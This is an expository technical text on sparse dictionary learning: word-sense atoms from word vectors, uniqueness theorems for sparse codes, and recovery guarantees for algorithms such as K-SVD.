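The matrix B is the same for every word, so a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of its average context. If discourse vectors vary widely, Σ⁻¹ is small, B is close to the identity, and the word's vector is close to that average.

### Why "tie" is a weighted sum

Imagine that someone has gone through the corpus and labelled every "tie" as tie₁ (the garment), tie₂ (the drawn match) or tie₃ (the act of fastening). Each label would have its own average context and hence its own vector. The windows that contain the unlabelled word are the windows of all three labels pooled together, so the average context of "tie" is the average of the three, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Multiplying by B keeps the weights, because B is linear. If the senses account for 60, 30 and 10 per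 cent of occurrences, then

v_tie ≈ 0.6 v_tie₁ + 0.3 v_tie₂ + 0.1 v_tie₃.

Word-vector algorithms solve complicated nonconvex problems, so it was not obvious that real vectors would behave this way. Arora and colleagues tested it by manufacturing ambiguous words. They picked two random words, replaced every occurrence of either with a new artificial word, and computed a vector for it while leaving all other word vectors unchanged. Over 100 such pairs, the cosine between the new vector and the plane spanned by the two original vectors averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. (A random direction in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08 with a given plane.)

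The weights did not match the theorem, though. The more frequent word's weight stayed near 1, and the rarer word's weight was about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of their frequencies. The table compares this formula with frequency weighting, taking the common word's weight as 1.

| Frequency ratio r | Rare word's weight, proportional to frequency | Rare word's weight, fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
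| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

Rare senses therefore do much better than the theorem would suggest, up to a point. The reason is probably a logarithm in the method that produced the vectors, which fits their inner products to a quantity related to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose the rarer word often appears near "goal" and the common one never does. After the merger, the number of co-occurrences with "goal" is unchanged, but the new word is 1 + r times as frequent as the rare word was. Its PMI with "goal" therefore drops by log(1 + r), a much smaller reduction than dividing by 1 + r. Arora and colleagues used this and some simplifying assumptions to derive coefficients of roughly 1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r) and 1 − c₂ log(1 + r), where c₁ and c₂ are small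 constants. One of the assumptions is that hardly any third word occurs near both of the merged words. This is reasonable for two random words, but less so for real senses, which are often related, like "tie" the garment and "tie" the act of knotting.

### One word is not enough

We can't recover the three sense vectors just from knowing that their sum is v_tie, because any two vectors p and q would fit, with v_tie − p − q as the third. A larger corpus doesn't help, since it only gives a more accurate v_tie.

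The other words supply the missing information. A discourse about clothing should make "shoe", "jacket" and the garment sense of "tie" likely, so all three should have a large inner product with the same direction. That direction can be used in place of the unknown v_tie₁. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a single dictionary of directions, which they call "atoms of discourse", shared by the entire vocabulary, with at most k atoms used for each word.

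The data were N = 60,000 word vectors in n = 300 dimensions, and the chosen dictionary had about m = 2,000 atoms, with k = 5 used per word. The vectors contain 18 million numbers, while the dictionary contains 600,000 and the codes add 300,000 non-zero coefficients. The model therefore has far fewer free numbers than it has to fit, whereas the decomposition of a single word had far more. This depends on the dictionary being small. With 60,000 atoms, each word could have its own atom and a code with a single entry, which would reveal nothing. With 2,000 atoms and five per word, each atom is used by 150 words on average. These counts don't prove that the best dictionary is unique, which depends on conditions discussed in the next section, but they do explain why it is reasonable to decompose many words together when decomposing one word alone is hopeless.

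Arora and colleagues fitted the dictionary with k-SVD, an alternating algorithm like Olshausen and Field's but with a hard limit on the number of active atoms. Nearly all the coefficients were positive, although the algorithm did not require this. They suggest this is because the discourses in which a word occurs explain its appearances better than the discourses in which it does not. The mostly positive coefficients resemble the proportions of a topic model.

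Most atoms have an obvious subject when one lists the nearest words. One atom has "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook" as neighbours, another has "mitochondria", "cytosol" and "membranes", and a third has "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor". The five atoms for "tie" have these neighbours:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
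- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The first atom is clearly the garment and the third is the drawn match. The second also concerns sport, so two atoms share one dictionary sense, and the opera atom seems to be an error. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. For "spring", the atoms cover car suspension, flowers, creeks, the months of the year and warm or humid weather. The last two both belong to the season, so here too an atom is closer to a kind of context than to a dictionary sense. Each word gets at most five atoms, however many meanings it has. Arora and colleagues tried basing the limit on a word's frequency, since common words tend to have more senses, but found the alternatives no better.

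The atoms can themselves be sparsely coded. When each atom was coded using at most two of 200 "meta-atoms", the atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of a biology direction and a chemistry direction.

### The police lineup

To measure how well the atoms capture senses, Arora and colleagues designed a test that people could also take. They chose 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses, according to WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings. College students represented each sense with eight related words. For the tool sense of "axe", these included "handle", "harvest", "wood" and "battle". The test-taker is given a word and 20 candidate senses, and must pick out the word's true senses from those of other, randomly chosen words.

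The algorithm takes the five atoms of the word and of each of its inflected forms, such as the plural, and shortlists the two candidates that best match each atom. It then returns the highest-scoring candidates. When it returned four per word, 65 per cent of its choices were correct (its precision), and it found 75 per cent of the true senses (its recall). Since a word has about 3.5 senses on average, guessing would give a precision of about 18 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent. Native English speakers, all graduate students in science or engineering, scored between 75 and 90 per cent on both measures, and non-native speakers did about as well as the algorithm.

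It also did better than the competing methods, though the comparisons vary in quality. An early version of the paper tested three algorithms that cluster the words near the target word, and these did little better than chance. They produced coherent clusters that had nothing to do with the word's meaning, such as "dog, dogs, breed" for "abstract". Their designers built them to group web search results, where such clusters do no harm, and Arora and colleagues did not try to adapt them. In the published version, the method instead outperforms two others, including a more recent geometric method by Mu, Bhat and Viswanath.

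The results also depend on the choice of word vectors. Precision fell by 2.3 points and recall by 5.8 with GloVe, a widely used set, but by 25 and 28 points with vectors from a non-negative sparse factorisation.

I would not read the 65 and 75 per cent as a measure of the atoms alone.

The score of each candidate also includes its similarity to the word's own vector, because 2,000 atoms are too coarse to separate all the senses in WordNet. The distractors are also fairly easy to reject, since they come from random other words and a rough match of subject is often enough to rule them out. The test shows that the atoms reflect real senses, but not that they would produce a correct list of senses without candidates to choose from.

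### Rare senses, dictionary size and context

The merging experiment gives a rough idea of how rare a sense can be before it disappears. In the fitted formula, the rare sense's weight reaches zero when the main sense is 100 times as frequent, but the sense probably becomes hard to find well before that. A cosine of 0.97 leaves about 6 per cent of the merged vector's squared length outside the plane of the two original vectors. If those vectors are equally long and roughly perpendicular, the rare word's weight of 0.15 at a ratio of 50 to 1 accounts for only about 2 per cent, which is less than the unexplained part. The formula fits only loosely, with a correlation of 0.67 between the rare word's coefficient and the negative logarithm of the ratio, so some rare senses will be easier to find than it predicts and others harder.

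The number of atoms is partly a matter of choice. Arora and colleagues settled on 2,000 after running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms from one run closely matched atoms from another, and merging two dictionaries and removing the duplicates gave one of about the same size. This agreement is evidence that the data determine many of the atoms, at least for dictionaries of this size. They discarded around 100 atoms that seemed meaningless because they were used by a great many words or had no words nearby.

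Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017), in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, found that enlarging the dictionary beyond a few thousand atoms makes the atoms repetitive, even though WordNet has far more meanings than that. They used the atoms to help build French and Russian versions of WordNet, but had to refine them first. For each pair of a word and one of its atoms, they searched for a small cluster of words close to the word, to the atom and to each other. The clusters could separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. The vectors therefore contain finer distinctions than the atoms express, and 2,000 is better understood as a workable level of detail than as the number of subjects in English.

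The most basic limitation is that these word vectors are static. "Tie" has the same vector, and so the same five atoms, in every sentence. Its code represents the available senses but not which one a particular sentence uses. In *xSense*, Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) added a separate step to choose the sense. They trained a sparse autoencoder on existing word vectors, took the five largest entries in a word's code, and weighted them using a summary of the surrounding sentence. A second network used the result to write a definition of the word.

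Their best system scored 40.0 on a large test set using BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference text, against 33.8 for a system that ignored context. For words absent from training, the two scored nearly the same, 12.4 and 12.0. The sparse code accounts for only part of the 40.0, because the best system also received the original word vector and the context directly. A version that had only the selected sense information scored 14.8 on the large test set. Chang and colleagues object that a discourse atom is not directly explainable, since one still has to inspect its nearest words and guess what it means. Modern language models compute a new activation for each occurrence of a word rather than relying on a static vector, and later researchers fitted dictionaries to those activations.

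### What follows about language

The random walk is useful for calculation but clearly false as an account of how people write. Text sampled from it would be a slowly changing jumble of related words without syntax. The success of the sense experiments gives the model little support, because the argument about "tie" requires only that a word's vector be approximately linear in its average context. Many other processes could produce text with that property.

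Sparsity doesn't follow from the random walk. The theorem expresses v_tie as a sum of sense vectors, but it is a further assumption that 2,000 shared directions can replace the sense vectors of 60,000 words. Arora and colleagues present this as a hope, and the evidence for it is the readable atoms, the agreement between runs and the lineup results. They also define a sense by the words that surround it, so whether "paint" has different senses in painting a wall and painting a mural depends on the neighbouring words. A lexicographer might use other criteria and reach a different answer.

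The sum also means something different for word vectors than for images. A photograph of two crossing edges contains both edges at once, whereas a sentence with "tie" in it normally uses only one sense of the word. The senses add up only because the algorithm pooled thousands of sentences into one vector. The experiments are good evidence that the major senses can be recovered after this pooling, but not that several meanings are present together whenever someone uses the word, or that a network processing one sentence represents its contents as a sparse sum.

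## Uniqueness theorems: when sparse data determine the dictionary

Different runs of sparse coding tend to find similar dictionaries. Many algorithms learn edges from photographs, and a large fraction of Arora and colleagues' discourse atoms reappeared when they restarted their algorithm. This agreement might only reflect something the algorithms have in common, but it would mean more if no other dictionary could fit the data with codes as sparse. Whether another dictionary could do so depends only on the data and the assumptions, so one can study the question before choosing an algorithm. Hillar and Sommer (2011) describe the practical benefit of uniqueness in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* If a data set has only one sparse coding, up to order and scale, then any method that reconstructs the data with at most k atoms per observation has found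 the original dictionary and codes.

### When the dictionary is known

Suppose first that A is known and there is no noise. The spark of A is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes s and t, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same observation, then A(s − t) = 0, so the atoms in the support of s − t are linearly dependent. That support has at most 2k members, so the spark is at most 2k. Therefore, if k is less than half the spark, each observation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries.

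The same argument makes a solution easy to verify if the spark is known. If a code has k non-zero entries, any other code for the same signal has at least spark − k. When k is less than half the spark, this bound is greater than k, so the code is the unique sparsest one and no further search is needed.

Since any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent, the spark is at most n + 1. Most matrices do well by this measure. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary with n ≥ 2k has a spark above 2k. But the spark is hard to compute, so people often use the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, extended the theory from pairs of orthogonal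 bases to arbitrary dictionaries, where coherence gives the condition

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To see why, suppose that p atoms are dependent, with c₁a₁ + … + cₚaₚ = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product with a₁ expresses c₁ as a sum of p − 1 terms, each at most μ|c₁| in absolute value. So |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|, and p is at least 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the bound is half of that.

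In the earlier example of three atoms in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Every pair has an absolute cosine of 1/2, so μ is 1/2. Both conditions require k < 1.5, so they guarantee unique codes only for k = 1. At k = 2, the codes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give the same point. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), which restates these conditions for sparse autoencoders, lists the looser requirement μ(k − 1) < 1. This guarantees that any k atoms are independent but not that codes are unique, since it allows k = 2 here.

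The coherence bound is often very pessimistic. One pair of atoms with a cosine of 1/3 is enough to limit it to k = 1, and a dictionary of overlapping edge detectors will have many such pairs. There is also a limit to how incoherent an overcomplete dictionary can be. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a family of inequalities due to Welch, the simplest of which implies

μ² ≥ (m − n) / (n(m − 1)).

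For three atoms in the plane, the right-hand side is 1/4, so the atoms in the example are as incoherent as possible. A dictionary the size of Arora and colleagues', with 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, must have μ of at least 0.053. Even at that minimum, it would satisfy the coherence bound only up to k = 9, whereas a typical dictionary of that size has a spark of 301, which allows k up to 150.

### Noise and the compressed-sensing threshold

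With noise, it is not enough that different codes give different observations. The observations must also lie far enough apart to tell the codes apart. The restricted isometry property expresses this with a number δ below 1 such that

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every s with at most 2k non-zero entries. Since the difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, codes a distance d apart produce observations at least √(1 − δ)d apart. For the three atoms and k = 1, δ is 1/2 and the factor is about 0.71. For k = 2 no δ below 1 exists, because a₁ − a₂ + a₃ is zero.

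Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from few linear measurements, relies on this property. Hillar and Sommer cite its standard threshold,

n ≥ Ck log(m/k),

where C is a constant that does not depend on n, m or k. When n is above the threshold, many kinds of random matrix have the property with high probability, and a practical method such as L1 minimisation can recover the code. With m = 2,000 and k = 5, k log(m/k) is about 30, so a few dimensions per active atom, multiplied by C, are enough. Uniqueness alone needs only n ≥ 2k, or 10 dimensions in this case. The extra dimensions make it possible to find the code efficiently and to tolerate noise.

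### From subspaces to atoms

Suppose that A is also unknown. The number of atoms must be limited, because otherwise each observation could be its own atom. With k = 1, the points lie on at most m lines through the origin, and those lines are the dictionary. If no two atoms are parallel, one point per atom is enough, because any other dictionary of m atoms that fits the data must also have one atom on each line.

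For larger k, the points with a given support lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the span of its atoms. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) used this in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* to prove uniqueness given enough samples on every support. Any k independent points span a k-dimensional subspace, whether or not they share a support. But if k + 1 points lie in one such subspace, they very probably share a support. Finding all such groups gives the subspaces, and intersecting the subspaces gives the atoms. For example, with k = 3, the subspaces for supports {1, 2, 3} and {1, 4, 5} meet in a single line, which contains a₁.

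This approach needs a great many samples. With m = 20 atoms and k = 3, there are 1,140 possible supports, so four samples on each requires 4,560 samples. With 2,000 atoms and k = 5, there are about 265 trillion supports, while Arora and colleagues had 60,000 word vectors.

According to Hillar and Sommer, the original theorem also requires any rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition. It further requires that, in both the true coding and the rival one, points with different supports never fall into the same k-dimensional subspace by accident. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that this last condition, though mild in practice, nearly assumes uniqueness from the start.

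Hillar and Sommer removed the restrictions on the rival dictionary, requiring only that it reproduce the data with k-sparse codes. They proved that a single fixed set of codes, whose size is k times the square of the number of supports, guarantees uniqueness for every A whose spark exceeds 2k. They also proved that if A is given and the coefficients are random, k + 1 points per support are again enough, with probability one. If the supports are also random, more points are needed to be confident of covering them all.

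Garfinkle and Hillar then showed that most supports are unnecessary. Their condition, the singleton intersection property, is that the supports containing any given atom have no other atom in common. For example, 20 atoms arranged in a circle need only the 20 runs of three neighbours as supports. Atom 3 then appears in {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, which share no other atom. Nine atoms in a three-by-three grid need only the three rows and three columns.

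In exchange, each support needs more points. Suppose 2,281 points have the true support {1, 2, 3}, and a rival dictionary of 20 atoms also codes each of them with three atoms. The rival has 1,140 possible supports, and two points per support would cover only 2,280, so at least three points must share a rival support. If those three points are in general position, they span the true subspace, which must therefore equal the span of three rival atoms. Repeating this for all 20 supports takes 45,620 points, and intersecting the subspaces determines the atoms.

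| Result | Samples for m = 20, k = 3 | Where the samples lie |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | 4,560 | all 1,140 supports, with restrictions on the rival |
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed codes for every suitable A | 3,898,800 | all supports |
| Hillar and Sommer, given A, random coefficients | 4,560 | all supports |
| Hillar and Sommer, random supports, at most 5% risk | 91,200 | wherever chance puts them |
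| Garfinkle and Hillar | 45,620 | 20 supports |

These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of their theoretical sample size.

Their theorem also covers noise. If a rival dictionary reproduces the clean observations to within ε, and ε is small enough, then each of its atoms lies within a constant times ε of a true atom, after reordering and rescaling. The constant grows as the angles between the subspaces shrink toward zero. In practice, two edge detectors with slightly different tilts are therefore much harder to separate than two unrelated atoms, even though the noiseless theorem applies to both pairs.

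The theorem allows some error in the assumed number of atoms, which is useful because nobody knows the right number for real data. With the circular arrangement, someone who looks for 22 atoms when there are 20 will still recover at least 16 of them, given enough samples for the larger dictionary. The guaranteed number falls by two for each atom beyond 22 and reaches zero at 30.

Garfinkle and Hillar wanted partly to explain why so many algorithms find the same edges in photographs. Their theorem would explain this if image patches were k-sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms plus small noise. But edges vary continuously in position and tilt, so that assumption is at best an approximation.

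### When atoms do not outnumber dimensions

Far fewer samples are enough if m is at most n and the atoms are independent. Any m − 1 atoms then span an (m − 1)-dimensional subspace, which Cohen and Gillis call a hyperplane. A point whose code has a zero for some atom lies on the hyperplane that omits that atom. There are only m hyperplanes, and they determine the dictionary because each atom lies where the m − 1 hyperplanes that include it meet. This fails in an overcomplete dictionary because the atoms that remain after removing one usually still span the whole space.

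Cohen and Gillis prove that the dictionary and the codes are unique if every hyperplane contains at least

⌊m(m − 2)/(m − k)⌋ + 1

points, where the brackets mean rounding down, and any m − 1 of those points are independent. With 20 atoms and ten active at a time, this is 37 points per hyperplane, so 740 well-spread points are enough. One sample more than k on every support would take over two million.

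These conditions are deterministic, so they also exclude unlucky arrangements that have probability zero under random sampling. For example, uniqueness can fail when m = 3 and k = 2. In a perspective drawing, each direction in three-dimensional space becomes a dot on the page, so the three atoms are the corners of a triangle and every data point lies on one of its sides. Cohen and Gillis give nine points, three on each side, that also lie on the sides of a second triangle, which disproves an earlier published claim that three points per side always suffice to determine the dictionary.

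Nine points can be enough if they are distributed differently, with four on one side, three on another and two on the third. Any triangle whose sides cover all nine points must have the line through the four as a side, because any other line crosses it at most once, and three such lines would cover at most three of the four points. The line through the next three points must also be a side, since the two remaining sides could otherwise cover at most two of them. The last side must pass through the last two points.

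With m = 4 and k = 3, nine points per hyperplane always determine the dictionary, but eight can leave two different dictionaries possible. When only one coefficient in each code is zero, any condition of this kind requires on the order of m³ points. When a fixed share of the coefficients is zero, the required number grows only in proportion to m. The theorems assume no noise.

### A criterion for overcomplete dictionaries

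Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, avoid counting supports by changing what counts as the best dictionary. Let Lᵢ be the sum of the absolute values of atom i's coefficients over all N observations. Their criterion can be written as

½ log det(AAᵀ) + √n · √(L₁² + L₂² + … + Lₘ²),

to be minimised over all pairs of dictionary and codes that reproduce the data exactly. The determinant measures a kind of volume of the dictionary. Shortening the atoms reduces the volume but makes the coefficients larger, so the two terms balance and there is no need for a separate rule that atoms have unit length.

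They prove that every minimiser has the true dictionary, up to order, sign and scale, if the true codes are scattered widely enough. To define "widely enough", they rescale each atom's coefficients so that their absolute values sum to one, then take every weighted sum of the N codes with weights between −1 and 1. These sums fill a region inside an m-dimensional cube, and the theorem requires this region to contain a certain large set. The sums fill the whole cube when every observation uses a single atom. The condition fails if two atoms always have equal coefficients, because the region is then flat in one direction.

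For random supports with Gaussian coefficients, Sun and Huang state that the condition holds with high probability once N reaches the order of (m²/n) log(m²/n). This is far fewer samples than counting supports requires, but it treats k as a fixed fraction of m. Keeping the dependence on k in their probability bound multiplies the sample size by (m/k)², a factor of 160,000 for 2,000 atoms with five active. The bound may well be loose. In their own test, with 20 atoms in ten dimensions and five active, 200 samples were enough to recover the dictionary almost exactly, although the full bound would require over 1,000.

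The criterion is also hard to use. Minimising it is NP-hard, and no known algorithm is certain to reach the minimum. (The next section turns to algorithms that do have guarantees, under stronger assumptions.)

### Knowing the dictionary without knowing the codes

Sun and Huang's main theorem concerns only the dictionary. To recover the codes as well, they also assume that L1 minimisation with the true dictionary finds every k-sparse code. When m is at most n and the atoms are independent, each observation has only one code, so this assumption is unnecessary. With an overcomplete dictionary, knowing the atoms isn't enough to determine which code produced a given point.

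If the spark exceeds 2k, identifying the dictionary does fix the codes. The recovered code, after reordering and rescaling, is a k-sparse code for the same observation under the true A, and there is only one of those. But Garfinkle and Hillar found that data can determine a dictionary whose spark is too small. In their example, with the atoms scaled to unit length, a₁ to a₅ are the axes of a five-dimensional space and

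a₆ = (a₁ + a₃ + a₅)/√3.

Each observation uses two neighbouring atoms on the circle 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and enough such observations determine all six atoms. The spark is only 4, however, and

√3a₆ − a₅ = a₁ + a₃.

An observation at this point has two codes with two non-zero entries each, one using atoms 5 and 6 and the other using atoms 1 and 3. Even someone who knows the dictionary perfectly can't tell from the point alone which pair produced it.

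This ambiguity requires an exact cancellation, so it has probability zero if the coefficients are continuous random variables. Noise makes it more common, because the two codes are also hard to tell apart near the cancellation. The problem is also more common when every data point uses every atom, as in Lewicki and Sejnowski's mixtures of three sources in two dimensions.

Conversely, the codes can be informative when the dictionary looks meaningless. Hillar and Sommer describe experiments in which researchers multiplied image patches of 16 by 16 pixels by a random matrix that halved their dimension, then learned a dictionary whose atoms looked like noise. But when they correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar edge-like functions reappeared. The uniqueness theorem predicts this if the compressed dictionary meets the spark condition, because compression changes the atoms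 but not the codes. An atom that nobody can interpret may therefore still have a meaningful pattern of activity.

### Atoms that always occur together

Suppose that a₁ and a₂ are independent and always appear in the same observations, as whiskers and fur might. Replace them with b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂, each scaled to unit length if desired. Any combination of the old pair is a combination of the new pair. For instance,

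3a₁ + a₂ = 2b₁ + b₂.

Every observation that used both atoms in the old pair uses at most two in the new pair, so the new dictionary fits the data exactly and its codes are at least as sparse. The same is true of any two independent directions in the plane of a₁ and a₂. More data of this kind can determine the plane more precisely, but not the two atoms within it. The singleton intersection property excludes this case because every support that contains a₁ also contains a₂.

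The argument uses only the number of non-zero coefficients. Assumptions about their sizes may separate the pair. For instance, independent component analysis can do so if the two coefficients are independent and at most one is Gaussian. But if the two coefficients always have the same ratio, a single atom can replace the pair, so a learner that minimises the number of active atoms will learn one atom for "furry with whiskers" instead of two separate features.

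A one-way dependence is enough to cause trouble. Let a₁ stand for "animal" and a₂ for "elephant", and suppose that a₂ appears only together with a₁, while a₁ also appears without it. Then

s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ = (s₁ − s₂)a₁ + s₂(a₁ + a₂),

so "elephant" could equally well be the direction a₁ + a₂. An L1 penalty does choose between the two, and it may choose the wrong one. If the atoms are perpendicular and both coefficients are 1, the original code costs 2, whereas a single unit-length atom along a₁ + a₂ costs only √2. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general form of this result for dictionary learning with an L1 penalty and non-negative codes. In an optimal solution, no feature switches on only while another is active. If the true features form such a hierarchy, the true dictionary is therefore not an optimum of that objective, and a better optimiser won't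 find it.

Real features that tend to occur together, like fur and whiskers, usually have exceptions, such as a hairless cat with whiskers. The uniqueness theorems can apply if the data include enough of these exceptions, but noise may hide them when they are rare.

### Which conditions one can check

The mutual coherence of a learned dictionary is easy to compute, taking about two million inner products for 2,000 atoms. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, prove that computing the spark and finding the best restricted isometry constant are both NP-hard. Finding a small set of dependent atoms proves that the spark is small, but failing to find one proves little. Average coherence is no substitute for these quantities. *Superposition Without Interference?* defines mean self-coherence as the average squared cosine between atoms,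 which would hardly change if two of the 2,000 atoms were almost identical, even though the uniqueness bound would drop to k = 1.

One can also count how many observations use each support in the learned codes and look for atoms that always appear together. These checks are useful because Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem can be applied without knowing the true dictionary. If a learned dictionary and its codes satisfy the theorem's conditions, every other solution with the same k, the same number of atoms and a small enough error must be close to it. However, checking all the conditions is generally computationally impractical. For sparse autoencoders, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that it is poorly understood whether the learned dictionaries make the sparse coding problem identifiable.

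No check on the learned solution can establish that a sparse model generated the data. A small reconstruction error at a chosen k and m shows only that a sparse description exists. A large error may put the data outside the theorems, which tolerate noise only below a threshold that depends on the dictionary. Olshausen and Field's edges, for example, left 10 per cent of the image variance unexplained, and nobody has shown that this is below the threshold for photographs.

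## Recovery guarantees: when an algorithm finds the dictionary

Even when a data set determines its dictionary, there may be no practical way to find it. The oldest uniqueness proof sorts points by the subspaces they share, which takes too much computation for all but tiny problems. With 20 atoms, three active at a time, and 4,560 points, there are about 18 trillion groups of four points to check.

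In practice, people learn a dictionary by trying to minimise an objective that is not convex. The sign ambiguity alone rules out convexity, because if A is a solution, so is −A, and in a convex problem their midpoint would be a solution too. That midpoint is a dictionary of zeros, which cannot reproduce the data. Sign flips and reorderings of the m atoms together give each minimum 2ᵐ·m! equivalent copies, which is more than 10²⁴ for 20 atoms.

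Any of these copies is an acceptable answer, but an algorithm can get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a wrong dictionary that no small change improves. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, plotted the objective for a case small enough to visualize, with two nearly perpendicular atoms in a plane and 1,000 points. Each coefficient was non-zero with probability 0.7, so about half the points used both atoms. The only two minima were the true pair of directions and the same pair in the other order. We can't draw such a plot for 2,000 atoms, so we need theorems to rule out spurious minima.

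### The K-SVD algorithm

The usual practical baseline is K-SVD, an algorithm designed for overcomplete dictionaries (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006). It generalises k-means clustering and also produced the discourse atoms for word vectors. Its goal is to minimise the total squared error ‖x − As‖² over all observations, with at most k non-zero entries in each code.

1. Start with m unit-length vectors, either random or taken from the data.
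2. Keep the dictionary fixed and find a k-sparse code for each observation. A common choice is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the observation, subtracts the best fit, picks the atom that best matches the remainder, and so on, refitting all the chosen coefficients each time.
3. Take one atom and collect the observations that use it. From each of them, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
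4. Replace the atom with the single direction that best fits these remainders. This direction is the leading singular vector of the matrix of remainders, hence the name (SVD stands for singular value decomposition). Update the atom's coefficients to match.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every atom, then return to step 2.

K-SVD updates each atom from only the observations that use it, so coefficients that were zero stay zero and the codes stay sparse. It sets the atom to the best direction for the current supports, whereas Olshausen and Field's procedure moves each atom a small step towards the part of the data not yet reconstructed.

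K-SVD's dictionary update can't increase the error, but its coding step can, because matching pursuit may miss the best code. Schnass (2013), in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, points out that K-SVD is certain to reach a local minimum if it finds the best code every time, but otherwise has no such guarantee in general. Even a local minimum may be the wrong one. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, tested K-SVD on noiseless data with 10 to 60 atoms. They restarted it five times per trial and kept the best result, but it sometimes got stuck even when the codes were quite sparse.

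### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

The true dictionary should at least be a local minimum of the objective. If it is, the dictionary is called locally identifiable, and a descent method that starts close enough will find it. Gribonval and Schnass studied this for L1 minimisation, which looks for the dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. They considered complete (square and invertible) dictionaries and drew each coefficient independently, making it non-zero with probability p and giving it a Gaussian value when non-zero. They avoided the Laplacian prior because it gives no exact zeros, so the minimum might only lie near the true dictionary.

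Two atoms are enough to see why zeros matter. Let a₁ and a₂ have cosine μ > 0, and tilt a₂ slightly by replacing it with a₂ + ta₁, rescaled to unit length. To first order in t, the coefficients that reproduce the same point change from s₁ and s₂ to

s₁ − ts₂ and (1 + tμ)s₂.

If s₁ was zero, it becomes non-zero and adds |t||s₂| to the cost. If s₁ was not zero, the change is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it, so the effect averages out. Since s₁ is zero with probability 1 − p, the average change in cost is the average of |s₂| multiplied by

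tμ + (1 − p)|t|.

Tilting a₂ towards a₁ always raises the objective. Tilting it away makes t negative, which contributes a decrease of μ|t| because atoms that overlap less need smaller coefficients. The true dictionary is therefore a local minimum if μ < 1 − p. This agrees with Gribonval and Schnass's two-dimensional simulations, where errors were rare when μ was below roughly 1 − p.

For larger complete dictionaries, Gribonval and Schnass proved that, given plenty of data, the true dictionary is a local minimum if the squared cosines between each atom and all the others sum to less than (1 − p)². The number of observations needs to grow only like m log m. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l_1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a weaker sufficient condition that is also almost necessary, because the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the inequality is strictly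 reversed.

With 1,000 atoms, the same cosine between every pair, and ten atoms active on average, Wu and Yu's condition allows a cosine of nearly 0.30, while Gribonval and Schnass's requires one below about 0.03. More generally, Wu and Yu guarantee local identifiability with up to about 1/μ² active atoms, provided that a fair share of the coefficients are zero, and they show that this order can't be improved for all dictionaries. Outside the allowed region, no algorithm that solves the L1 problem can return the true dictionary.

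Schnass asked the same question about the objective that K-SVD tries to minimise. If the data are noiseless and exactly k-sparse, the true dictionary gives zero error, so it is trivially a minimum. The interesting case is approximately sparse codes. Her theorem covers overcomplete dictionaries that form a tight frame, meaning that their atoms cover all directions evenly. It assumes that the coefficients are a fixed list of decreasing values in random order with random signs, and that the k largest stand out clearly from the rest. Under these conditions, the true dictionary is exactly a local minimum when data are unlimited. With N observations, there is a local minimum within a distance of order mN^(−1/4) of the true dictionary, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data.

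In her counterexample, the learner assumes too few active atoms. The atoms are perpendicular and every observation is the sum of two of them, with coefficients of 1 or −1, but the learner uses only one atom per observation. Tilting a₂ slightly towards a₁ improves the fit to observations that contain both with the same sign. It doesn't worsen the fit to any other observation, because the learner can always use an atom other than a₂. The true dictionary therefore isn't even a local minimum, so starting the learner there would not help.

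### Exact recovery of a complete dictionary

Spielman and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm proven to find the dictionary without a good starting point. They assumed a complete dictionary A and no noise. The N observations are the columns of a matrix X, and their codes are the columns of S, so X = AS. Each row of S lists the coefficients of one atom across the data set. Because A is invertible, every row of S is a weighted sum of rows of X, and vice versa, so the two sets of rows span the same space. We can compute this space from the data without knowing A.

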